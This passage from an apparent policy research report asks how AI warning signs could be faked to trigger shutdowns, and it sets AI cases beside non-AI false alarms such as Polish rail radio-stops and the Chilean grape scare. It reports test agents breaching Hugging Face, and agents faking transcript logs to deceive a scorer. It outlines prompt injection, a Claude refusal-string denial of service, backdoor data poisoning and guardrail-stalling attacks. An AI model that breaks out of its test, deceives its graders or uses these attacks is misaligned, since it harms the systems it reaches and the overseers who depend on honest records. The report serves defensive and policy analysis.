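In his letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

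Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often than before. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards.

These changes may make the models safer, but the halt ended through negotiation, without either side having to show that its view of the jailbreak was correct. If an attacker caused a similar suspension with a misleading report, the target might have to accept lasting restrictions to get its model back, even if its engineers were right.

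Anthropic also committed to developing a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which could shorten such disputes. It began drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Under the draft, severity depends on how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on the first criterion. Officials who disagreed could have asked CAISI to run the same comparison.

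Suspending Fable 5 caused less disruption than suspending a longer-established model would have, because it had been on the market for only three days and few organisations could have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the error message Willison received recommended one of them, Opus 4.8, as a replacement. Even so, according to SiliconANGLE, the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in the United Kingdom had lost access overnight while using the model for vital research.

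### Tracing the Hugging Face breach

In June, officials acted quickly on a finding whose importance was disputed. That summer, by contrast, OpenAI's staff missed or failed to act on several warnings before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software vulnerabilities. They also found that the agents being tested were using an internal server for software packages as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. They understood roughly what the agents were doing but misjudged how serious it was.

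The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system". It was not yet known whose agents they were. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an AI agent framework.

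OpenAI discovered the connection while investigating something else. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its security tool flagged unusual activity involving accounts linked to the package server. Responders traced this to ExploitGym as well and began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. At first, they had no evidence linking the activity to Hugging Face.

On 20 July, responders found credentials for Hugging Face's systems in files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two while responding to the breach. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day.

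The matches were stronger evidence together than any one was alone. A server address by itself is weak evidence, because a human intruder could plant it to frame OpenAI. But OpenAI was also investigating its own agents' use of that storage account, and had found credentials there that Hugging Face independently recognised as stolen.

Reconstructing the attack took longer. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on an outside computing service and matched them with its own platform's records, according to the account quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). It published this reconstruction on 27 July. Three days later, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, it corrected its description of third parties' roles to say that an unknown outsider had set up one of the systems the agents used and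 that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test. Early mistakes like these could hurt an innocent company if officials were already looking for someone to shut down.

### How reliable were the records?

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine its agents' behaviour. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended.

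The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. To check that the record was reasonably complete, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

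In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked parts of the log to make it look as if they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. They were trying to deceive the test's automatic scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

The copy of the message board had a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, the day after agents gained administrator access to the server that held the board. The agents could have changed or deleted messages, although METR thought this unlikely.

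METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which were too long for three people to get through. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had lied about what it read, but was not confident in its own ability to detect a lie.

This casts little doubt on OpenAI's responsibility, which the company admitted and the transcripts support. It would matter more to a company trying to prove a warning false. Its main defence would be its own logs, and officials who had read METR's report could reasonably ask whether an AI system had altered them.

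METR's work was also narrower than a full inquiry. OpenAI set the scope, could remove confidential information from the report, and excluded its own investigation from review. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### How the timelines compare

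| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Amazon's warning to the loss of Fable 5 | About a day |
| The Commerce Department's order to the loss of Fable 5 | 4 hours 38 minutes |
| The order to the lifting of controls | 18 days |
| End of the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's finding that its agents were probably responsible | 7 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure to the same finding | 4 days |
| End of the attack to METR's report | 44 days |

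If officials had responded to Hugging Face's disclosure as fast as they responded to Amazon, they would have ordered a halt around 17 July. OpenAI was then still asking whether it was a victim. Officials would have had to guess whose models to stop, and a false tip naming another company could have led them to stop the wrong ones. That company would have denied involvement, but OpenAI could have denied it just as sincerely on the same day, so officials would have had little reason to trust either denial.

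Stopping an AI system completely can also take longer than cutting off its users. Anthropic disabled two public models in an evening. OpenAI began stopping its tests on 19 July but did not shut down all known work involving the family of experimental models behind most of the attack until 23 July. It found and shut down another version on 29 July. A quick halt may therefore be easiest for a commercial service that many people use, even when the danger lies in internal research.

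Two real incidents cannot show how long it would take to expose a fake one. OpenAI and Hugging Face found matching records because both had traces of the same event. After a forged incident, a falsely accused company would have no matching records to find, and would have to persuade officials that the lack of a match was evidence of forgery. That could take longer than a week. But an engineer might expose a careless forgery within hours by noticing a server name that the company had never used.

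The speed of the June suspension may also be a poor guide to how quickly officials would act on a stranger's warning. Amazon had its own security researchers, and its chief executive could speak to the Treasury Secretary on the day he raised the matter. An anonymous informant would probably have waited longer for a hearing. These cases also don't show how often officials receive an alarming report and decide to do nothing, since such decisions rarely become public. Any estimate of an attacker's chances would need to account for those reports.

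## How could an AI warning sign be faked?

An attacker without Amazon's access to the White House would need stronger evidence to get an AI system halted. The evidence he could fake depends on what he controls. He needs only a document or a willing witness to forge a report. He can stage real misbehaviour only if he gets his own text in front of the model, either while it is working or while its developer is training it. He must carry out a break-in himself before he can blame it on an AI.

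Researchers have run many experiments with planted text, mostly on small systems. The closest evidence for forged reports and disguised break-ins is a false story that nobody planned and a website where people posed as AI agents.

### Forged reports

A forger can invent a log, doctor a screenshot, synthesise a recording of an engineer's voice, or pay someone to claim to work at the company and to have seen something alarming. The forger never touches the AI system, so any traces are in the report itself or in how it reached the official. This kind of forgery could be used to try to trigger the proposed US and UK powers, but not OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

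In 2023, a false story about a rogue AI spread around the world without a forged document. It began with a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London, which PolitiFact dates to 23 and 24 May. Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI* quotes the society's summary of the talk, which described a simulated mission. An AI-controlled drone had to find anti-aircraft missile sites and get a human operator's permission to destroy them. According to the summary, the drone earned points for each site destroyed, so it killed the operator when he refused permission. After its trainers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower he used to send orders.

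None of this had happened, even in a simulation. The society published its summary on 26 May, but few people noticed until 31 May, when social media users began sharing screenshots. Many of their posts left out that the event was supposedly simulated. News outlets worldwide picked up the story the next day. TWZ, a defence news site, reported it as a real Air Force test and later added a correction. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and on 2 June the society added a note in which Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. According to Sandboxx, people kept posting the original story as fact and mostly ignored the correction.

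The story was persuasive because Hamilton had the right job and described a behaviour that AI researchers worry about. He called it a "plausible outcome". An attacker could look for the same combination and pay a witness who, unlike Hamilton, would not withdraw the account within days. Hamilton's correction did much more to settle the matter than the Air Force's denial, which was true but which a guilty organisation might also have issued.

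No official is known to have halted anything because of the drone story, which described an experiment rather than a product that a regulator could suspend. A similar story about a named commercial model would be more useful to an attacker, but it would also be easier to check, since the company would have records of what its model did.

Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traced a widely shared screenshot back to the Royal Aeronautical Society's report. Searching for the original also exposes many forged screenshots, because an invented post has no original to find.

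### People posing as AI agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion forum only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents appeared to be founding a religion, inventing a private language and writing manifestos that declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

Much of the alarming material on Moltbook probably came from people, as *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) documents. The security firm Wiz found that the site's database was unprotected and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. The news outlet 404 Media found that the exposed system let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, found that several of the most popular screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed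 on the site.

When a post does exist, investigators have to work out whether an agent or a person was behind it. Li used the timing of posts to judge this. Moltbook's agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which wakes each agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to post. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which makes the timing less regular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. An agent that posts almost exactly every four hours scores close to zero, while an account whose gaps vary widely can score above two. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1.0 as a sign of human influence.

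Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. Li then looked for the origins of six viral phenomena, including the religion and the claims of consciousness. None had started with a clearly autonomous account. Four traced back to accounts with irregular timing, one grew out of the site's instructions to agents, and one showed a mixed pattern.

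Li tested the method using a security shutdown that took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so a person had to reconnect each one. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This mainly shows that those accounts had attentive owners, who need not have written or requested any particular post, though Li takes it as confirmation that irregular accounts had humans behind them. Promotional language and other signs of human involvement in the posts' content also showed no association with timing. Finding that a post was "human-influenced" is therefore much weaker than finding that a human wrote it.

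*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), another study of Moltbook, did not independently check that the accounts were non-human. The busiest account in the study posted 6,384 times in 15 days, which suggests automation, but a person can automate an account and still choose what it says.

An attacker who knew about the timing test could defeat it by scheduling his posts. He could also make a handful of accounts look like a mass movement. On Moltbook, four accounts produced 32% of all comments, coordinating their activity less than a second apart, until the site intervened and their share fell to 0.5%.

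The timing test would also be slow in an emergency. Li used 14 days of data and published about two weeks after the site opened. An official who feared that thousands of agents were conspiring would have had to decide long before then. However, she could have learned within hours that some screenshots showed posts that did not exist.

### Hidden instructions

An outsider can stage misbehaviour by a real AI system through prompt injection, which means inserting text that makes a model do what the attacker wants. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) describe an indirect form, in which the attacker puts the text in material that the model will read for somebody else, such as a web page, a customer review or a file. The attack works when the model follows instructions regardless of who wrote them.

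To stage a warning sign, the attacker would need to know roughly what an agent reads and be able to add to it. The attacker would then choose an action for the agent that looks like rebellion, such as deleting records or switching off a monitor. Unlike a forged report, such an action could set off OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

The planted text should appear in the agent's transcript if the company keeps a full copy of what the agent read. A link to the page is not enough, because the attacker can edit the page later. Engineers could then run the same task with and without the suspicious document, many times each because a model can respond differently to the same input. If the agent misbehaved only when the document was present, that would be good evidence that an outsider had caused it. The engineers would struggle to finish these runs within OpenAI's 30 minutes unless they already suspected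 the right document.

One small attack of this kind exploited a safety feature. Anthropic had published a test phrase that made its Claude models stop and refuse, so that developers could check how their software handled refusals. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that anyone who got the phrase into text Claude was reading could stop it. If the application saved the conversation and sent it again with each new request, Claude would keep refusing until somebody removed the phrase.

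*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), an unverified blog post in the voice of an AI agent, describes such an attack from the victim's side. Somebody left the phrase on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, along with a comment about testing "the claude killswitch", and the agent's scheduled session ended every time it fetched the page. Finding the cause still took 12 hours, because the session ended without an error message and looked like any other crash. Anthropic had disabled the phrase by May 2026, according to Frichette.

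The phrase could only stop Claude from responding, and an agent that stops responding does not look dangerous. But if it takes 12 hours to find a publicly documented phrase with a comment beside it, a carefully hidden instruction could take much longer to find.

### Planted training data

Data poisoning requires more preparation. The attacker plants examples in a model's training data to teach it a chosen behaviour. This is often a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until it receives a particular code phrase. The attacker could then choose when it misbehaves.

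Developers train large models partly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. Researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025).

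The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained an extract of ordinary text, followed by the code phrase and then gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the model would produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise. They trained three models for each combination of settings, for a total of 72.

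A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data when they trained other behaviours. They taught a model to switch from English to German after the code phrase. They also poisoned fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model, so that Llama 3.1 8B would comply with harmful requests when the phrase followed them.

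No public experiment appears to show an outsider using poisoned data to make a model look misaligned, as if it were pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Gibberish looks like a malfunction rather than misalignment. The fine-tuning result comes closer, because an attacker could film a supposedly safe model giving dangerous advice and present the film as proof that its safeguards had failed. Souly and colleagues left more complex behaviour for future work, such as an agent that takes harmful actions in certain situations, and do not know whether it would require more poisoned documents.

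Their models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and they did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the safety training that follows. Earlier studies they cite give no clear answer. When they continued training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened. An attacker would also have to get documents past the developer's filters and wait for the model's release without knowing whether the backdoor had worked.

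If the attack succeeded, the poisoned documents would remain in the developer's training data, and the developer could search for them after learning the code phrase. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders can inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has acted. Defenders can also test similar phrases. In the experiments, the backdoored models behaved normally when a phrase was close but not identical to the code phrase. If a model becomes dangerous only after one odd string of words, investigators should suspect that someone trained it to respond that way.

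The attacker could show officials an edited recording that omits the phrase. Officials could protect themselves by asking for the complete input and trying it on the model. If the source refused to provide it, officials would have a reason to wait for other evidence, but the refusal would not prove that the warning sign was fake, since an honest whistleblower might fear being identified.

### False alarms in safety filters

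Researchers have tested small-scale false alarms most thoroughly in safety filters, which block requests that look harmful. Zhang and colleagues used a phrase of about 30 characters to make Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of ordinary requests. They assumed that the attacker knew the filter's parameters, which are public for Llama Guard, and could alter the template that the victim's software adds to every request. The attacker might do this by exploiting a software flaw or by tricking the victim into installing a bad template.

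The attack was much weaker against OpenAI's GPT-4o, a commercial system whose parameters Zhang and colleagues could not access. Working by trial and error, they got it to refuse at most 15.5% of ordinary requests. Phrases designed for Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7% of the time.

Two tested defences reduced the attack's success, but with them the filter caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones, even when nobody was attacking it.

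An attacker who can add to the documents that a victim's AI system uses does not need access to the victim's software. Many organisations use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search tool finds the documents closest to a user's question and a language model answers from them. These documents may include reviews, forum posts or wiki pages that anyone can write.

Shafran and colleagues planted a single "blocker" document for each question they wanted to suppress. It began with the question, so that the search tool would find it, and continued with text they had refined through repeated queries to the system. In tests on six small and medium-sized open models, the blockers stopped the system from answering 28% to 73% of the questions it had answered before, depending on the model and settings. The search tool never retrieved a blocker for an unrelated question. Most blockers failed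 when the researchers switched to a different model.

Models that scored higher on safety tests tended to be easier to jam. Shafran and colleagues suggest this is because the tests partly reward reluctance to answer, which the blockers exploit.

A year later, *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) described a simpler method. They planted text containing an obviously forbidden request, and the model refused to answer the user's innocent question as well. This blocked 79% of the targeted questions on GPT-4 in one dataset and about 25% in two others.

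These methods work less well on newer models. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated both on a common set of questions. The forbidden-request method succeeded 75% of the time on the older Llama 3 8B but only 6% on GPT-5.2, and it failed completely once a filter screened the documents for hidden instructions. The success rate of the blocker documents fell from 64% on Llama 3 8B to 22% on GPT-5.2, and to 5% with the filter.

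Li and colleagues then built an attack that contains no instructions for a filter to catch. The attacker plants a document that makes the subject of the user's question look risky. If the user asks who someone is, for example, the document might contain a claim that a protective order covers that person's identity, and the model refuses under its own rules. Models from different companies refuse for similar reasons, so attackers can test the document on a model they own and use it against one they have never tried. Across nine models, including GPT-5.2, the attack's success rate after filtering was 67.3% higher, in relative terms, than the average for the best earlier methods.

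This is an induced shutdown limited to one question. As companies make models better at ignoring hidden instructions, attackers have more reason to use false evidence, because a model has to give some weight to the facts it reads.

### When the checker itself stalls

A newer attack can affect many agents at once. Some AI agents now have a guardrail, a second AI model that checks each action before the agent carries it out. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that resembled the guardrail's own safety analysis. The guardrail treated this text as part of its task and kept reasoning while the agent waited for permission.

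They designed the text on one open model and then tried it on eight others, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. It made the guardrails produce 13 to 63 times as much text as usual, whereas six earlier methods increased it to at most 1.2 times. In trials with four complete agent systems, the longest delays were 18 to 148 times the normal checking time. When several agents shared a guardrail, a single poisoned document could delay them all, because their requests queued behind the stalled one.

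An operator can limit how long the guardrail reasons, but must then decide what the agent does when time runs out. If the agent goes ahead, an attacker can use the delay to get a dangerous action through, and if it stops, the attacker can use the delay to shut it down. Zhou and colleagues found no simple way around this choice. More capable guardrails sometimes reasoned for even longer because they followed the planted structure more closely.

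OpenAI's 30-minute rule also stops the activity when time runs out, so an attacker could exploit it by delaying the human investigators.

### From a blocked request to a national halt

Even so, these experiments fall far short of halting a national service. Most of the blocking attacks affect one user or one question at a time. In the simplest version of their attack, Suo and colleagues planted one text per question, which took 4,232 texts for one dataset. People ask a national service millions of questions in different words, and its customers use separate collections of documents, many of which outsiders cannot edit. The attacker would have to succeed in each one.

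The damage is also easier to repair. An operator who notices a sudden rise in refusals can remove the document, start a new conversation, or hand the task to a person, as Frichette recommends, and doesn't need a regulator's approval to restart.

A model that refuses too often looks overcautious. To cause a halt, an attacker would need a trigger holder to mistake a surge of blocked requests for a surge of dangerous ones. A company could make this possible by automatically suspending a model whenever its filter flagged more than a set share of traffic. The attacker would then only have to fool the filter often enough to cross that threshold. None of these studies tested such a rule, so their success rates are little help in estimating the chance of shutting down a whole model.

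### Humans who imitate an autonomous AI

A disguised attack is the hardest method because the attacker has to do real damage. To make a break-in at a water utility look like the work of a runaway AI agent, the attacker would need access to the utility's computers and enough knowledge of such agents to imitate their behavior. He might run commands at machine speed, leave notes that read like a model's reasoning, or use login details stolen from a real agent. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of such a disguise.

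The simplest way for an attacker to pose as an AI agent would be to use stolen login details. On Moltbook, anybody with an agent's access key could post in its name, so the name on a post did not prove who had written it. An investigator who relied on the name would have accused the agent's owner.

Timing might reveal a human intruder, because people sleep, take breaks and need time to read. Li's method would need adapting, though, because it relies on agents that wake at set intervals, and an agent in the middle of an attack would probably work without pausing. Investigators could look for gaps in activity that match nighttime in one time zone, or for delays after the victim's system returned something unexpected. A prepared script can run at machine speed but often fails when something unexpected happens, so a human might have to step in then. An attacker who rehearsed on a copy of the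 system could leave fewer of these delays.

Records kept by AI companies offer a stronger check. An agent that runs on a commercial model sends a request to the provider at nearly every step, and investigators can compare those requests with the commands on the victim's computers. Matching records helped to identify OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach. If no provider has matching requests, the attack may have been carried out by a person, or by an openly available model running on the attacker's own machines. The lack of a match would help to clear a particular company, but it wouldn't show whether an AI was involved.

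The disguise is hardest to detect when the attacker uses a real agent. He could tell it to break into the utility and would have to hide only his role in instructing it, because the speed of the attack, the agent's written reasoning and the provider's records would all be genuine. The proposed UK powers could apply even if his role were known.

To expose him, investigators would need to know who opened the account, who paid for it and what the agent's first instruction was. The AI provider holds most of those records, and it may be the company that officials are about to shut down.

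## What happened when people faked alarms in other systems?

Outside AI, people have stopped trains, flights and food imports with false alarms, often at almost no cost. The five cases below are imperfect comparisons. In two of them, nobody has established whether the alarm was false, and in a third the attackers probably never meant to stop anything.

### Forged stop signals on Polish railways

An emergency radio signal called "radio-stop" applies the brakes of every Polish train that receives it. In 2023, the signal was unencrypted and carried no proof of who had sent it.

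On Friday, 25 August 2023, someone sent the signal near Szczecin, in north-western Poland. More than 20 trains stopped at about 11:30 pm, and traffic resumed at around 2 am, according to CFTS, a Ukrainian transport news portal. On Sunday morning, five passenger trains and one freight train stopped in the east of the country, according to Newswav's *Unidentified assailants use radio signals to halt Polish trains*. Police in Białystok arrested two men that day, aged 24 and 29, and found radio equipment on them. One was a police officer. Notes from Poland (2023) reported that the men were accused of sending the signal three times that morning.

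The equipment costs about $30, according to a Wired report cited by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The stops injured nobody, and the railway operator said passengers had never been in danger.

Some railway staff heard the Russian national anthem over their radios. Stanisław Żaryn, a senior Polish security official, said the saboteurs had acted in support of Russia, according to The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack*. A cybersecurity website described the incidents as probably a prank. The railway operator recorded several hundred cases of misuse of the signal a year and had long treated them as hooliganism, according to Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions*.

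Poland could tolerate so many false stops because each one did little harm. The signal cannot switch a train to another track or derail it, and it reaches only trains within range of the transmitter. Trains can move again once staff confirm that the line is clear. There is no clear public record of a rule change after the August incidents.

The forged signal was closer to theft of authority than to an induced shutdown, because the senders posed as people entitled to stop trains and no official weighed any evidence. Verifying the sender's identity would prevent most such stops.

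### The malware that shut down a Saudi refinery

At 7:43 pm on 4 August 2017, two emergency shutdown systems at Petro Rabigh, a refinery complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast, took part of the site offline. The engineers on duty saw nothing unusual on their screens or the plant floor, according to E&E News' *The inside story of the world's most dangerous malware* (2019).

The refinery had a safety instrumented system, a set of controllers that stop an industrial process when they detect dangerous conditions. Attackers had gained remote access to a workstation that engineers used to program these controllers, and had tried to replace the controllers' code with malware called Triton. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, analysed the code and found that the malware relied on a previously unknown bug. Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System* reported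 that the bug let the attackers alter the controllers' memory and run their own programs.

The controllers shut the process down when a check of their own code failed, according to the *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022). The company investigated the unexplained shutdown and discovered the malware. It is unclear how long the affected units stayed offline.

Nobody had faked a sign of danger. Security Affairs' *Triton malware was developed by Iran and used to target Saudi Arabia* quotes an analysis by the security firm FireEye, which judged with moderate confidence that the attackers were developing a way to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down "inadvertently". FireEye did not name a culprit at the time. *Triton (2017)*, an entry in the cyber incident database of CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre, links the malware to a research institute owned by the Russian government.

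Triton is good evidence for Gruetzemacher's view that AI circuit breakers should fail safe. If the controllers had kept running after the failed check, the refinery would have operated with a safety system that attackers could control, and its engineers would have had no reason to look for an intrusion.

The incident also confirms the weakness of that design, since the attackers stopped part of a refinery without trying to. But they needed access to a protected workstation and a bug that the manufacturer didn't know about, so this was far harder than sending a radio signal. Cyber Security Hub reports that Schneider sent its customers a security alert and worked with the US Department of Homeland Security. Nobody appears to have proposed making the controllers slower to shut down, which would have been an odd response to an attack on the safety system itself.

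### Cyanide in Chilean grapes

On 2 March 1989, an anonymous man called the US embassy in Santiago and said he had injected cyanide into fruit bound for the United States and Japan. He said he wanted to draw attention to the living conditions of Chilean workers, but did not say which fruit or which ship. GAO's *Food Tampering* (1990), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, gives a day-by-day account of what followed.

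The State Department thought the call was a hoax, but the Customs Service held all Chilean fruit at American ports the next day as a precaution. It kept most of the fruit there until 6 March, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also concluded that the threat was a hoax, so one telephone call stopped Chile's fruit exports to its largest market for a weekend.

George Jones, then second-in-command at the embassy, blamed the hold on how his staff passed on the warning. In an oral history published by ADST (2017), an association that records diplomats' memories, he said the embassy had reported the call in an unclassified cable, so the report reached agencies that, in his view, could not tell good information from bad. The State Department told the embassy never to send such a report unclassified again.

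The man called again on 8 March and insisted he was serious. The State Department still thought it was a hoax, but the FDA decided to inspect 1% to 2% of all Chilean fruit. On 12 March, an inspector in Philadelphia found three odd-looking grapes in a crate from a ship called the Almeria Star. An FDA laboratory tested two of them and measured about 0.003 milligrams of cyanide, well below a fatal dose.

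The next day, the FDA had Customs suspend all fruit imports from Chile, asked shops to destroy the fruit they had, and warned people not to eat any at home. The FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, phoned the US ambassador, Charles Gillespie, that night. Gillespie recalled that Young was not sure he was doing the right thing or that anyone knew what was going on, but said "we absolutely have no choice".

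Young's position was hard to dispute at the time. The FDA's experiments had shown that a person could inject a lethal dose of cyanide into fruit, and that the fruit could still look edible days later. Accidental contamination might have followed a pattern that inspectors could use to estimate how much other fruit was affected. The FDA concluded that it could not do this for the grapes because someone appeared to have poisoned them deliberately.

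### Who poisoned the grapes?

Two weeks after the discovery, Young told reporters that officials still did not know who had injected the grapes (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1989). Chile's fruit industry suspected that nobody in Chile had done it. Its supporters argued that cyanide could not have survived the ship's 13-day voyage, or that the FDA had contaminated the sample in its laboratory.

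One group of Chilean researchers found that cyanide escapes from grapes so quickly that somebody must have injected it no more than four hours before the FDA's test. But they had used unrefrigerated grapes, and the Almeria Star's cargo was refrigerated. A University of California study done for the Chilean exporters found that grapes could retain cyanide for up to 21 days if they had absorbed it from injected grapes nearby. In the FDA's studies, some refrigerated fruit kept cyanide at levels similar to those in the Philadelphia sample.

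GAO hired four outside chemists to review the laboratory's work. The FDA had used two tests. In the first, a strip of treated paper turns blue in hydrogen cyanide gas. A second analyst repeated this test and got the same result. The other test measures the amount of cyanide by how much light a coloured solution absorbs. Critics objected that the laboratory had changed the standard procedure and completed its worksheets three days late. The chemists considered the change reasonable, and GAO found other records from the day of the test. GAO and the FBI both traced the sample from the dock to the laboratory and found no serious gap.

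This makes an error in the laboratory unlikely, but the discovery remains strange. If only one crate on the ship held poisoned fruit, inspectors who planned to open at most 2% of the crates had about a one-in-fifty chance of finding it. If the caller had poisoned many crates, the inspectors should have found more. *FDA's Unwavering Commitment to Our Public Health Mission* (Abram, McMeekin and Burrows, 2020) reports that they eventually examined about 12,000 boxes from the Almeria Star and found nothing else. The FDA later cleared more than nine million crates of Chilean fruit without finding any more tampering. The inspectors may have been lucky, or someone may have tampered with the grapes after they reached the United States. The caller may still have told the truth.

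Several laboratories and two government bodies examined real physical evidence. They could establish that the grapes contained cyanide, but not who had put it there. An attacker could try to create the same uncertainty with a staged warning sign.

### The cost of the fruit halt and the restart

The suspension lasted five days. Canada also banned Chilean fruit, and West Germany, Denmark and Hong Kong stopped importing it, according to *The Grapes of Wrath*, a 1994 law review note. About 25,000 Chilean workers lost their jobs. Chile's exporters estimated the loss at $333 million or more, a figure GAO did not check. Chile's fruit exports to the United States recovered to a record the following year.

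The two governments ended the halt by agreeing how much fruit to inspect. The FDA calculated that it needed to check 10% of shipments to be confident of finding any more poisoned fruit. Chile proposed 1% to 2%, because inspections were slow and expensive. They settled on 5% for recent shipments and 1% for older ones, and the industry hired about 650 temporary workers to do the checks. The FDA learned of a third threatening call on 17 March, the day the governments announced the plan, but it let the imports resume.

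At a 5% inspection rate, a single poisoned crate would have had a 95% chance of getting through. Young admitted that it was "impossible to assure 100% safety". The fruit trade restarted quickly because officials accepted the remaining risk, with extra security in Chile, and did not ask exporters to prove that no poisoned grape remained. The increased inspections ended in mid-April, and no permanent rule for judging anonymous threats seems to have followed.

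An earlier threat had caused a much longer halt on less evidence. In 1985, someone wrote to the US embassy in Sri Lanka claiming to have poisoned tea with cyanide. GAO reports that the FDA refused entry to Sri Lankan tea for four months, although it found no cyanide in the tea it sampled and received no further threats. These two halts were exceptional. Between 1984 and 1989, the FDA investigated about 3,800 threats and incidents of tampering, and the Chilean grapes were the first imported product it found to have been tampered with before reaching the country.

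About 2,500 Chilean growers and exporters, with several American importers, sued the US government for $212 million. They lost without a trial on whether the laboratory had been careless. According to the legal database Syfert's summary of the 1995 appeal, the government was immune because the testing merely supplied facts for a policy decision, and the law protects such decisions. Six judges dissented in *Fisher Bros. Sales v. United States*, in an opinion by Roth that objected to protecting a decision that resulted from negligent laboratory work. *Case of Sour Grapes Shows Suing the FDA Doesn't Pay* (Volokh, 1996) reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

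This outcome gives officials a reason to halt when they are unsure. Young would have faced terrible criticism if a child had died from a Chilean grape, while the cost of stopping imports fell on Chilean growers, who could not recover it from his agency. But the halt also led people to question the motives behind it. Jones recalled that a prominent Chilean businessman accused him on the radio of plotting the halt to punish the Pinochet government. Engel (2001) later argued in *Poisoned grapes, mad cows and protectionism* that the ban possibly counted as protectionism. Neither accusation proves bad faith, but people have more reason to suspect another motive when a halt rests on two grapes.

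### Hoax bomb threats to Indian airlines

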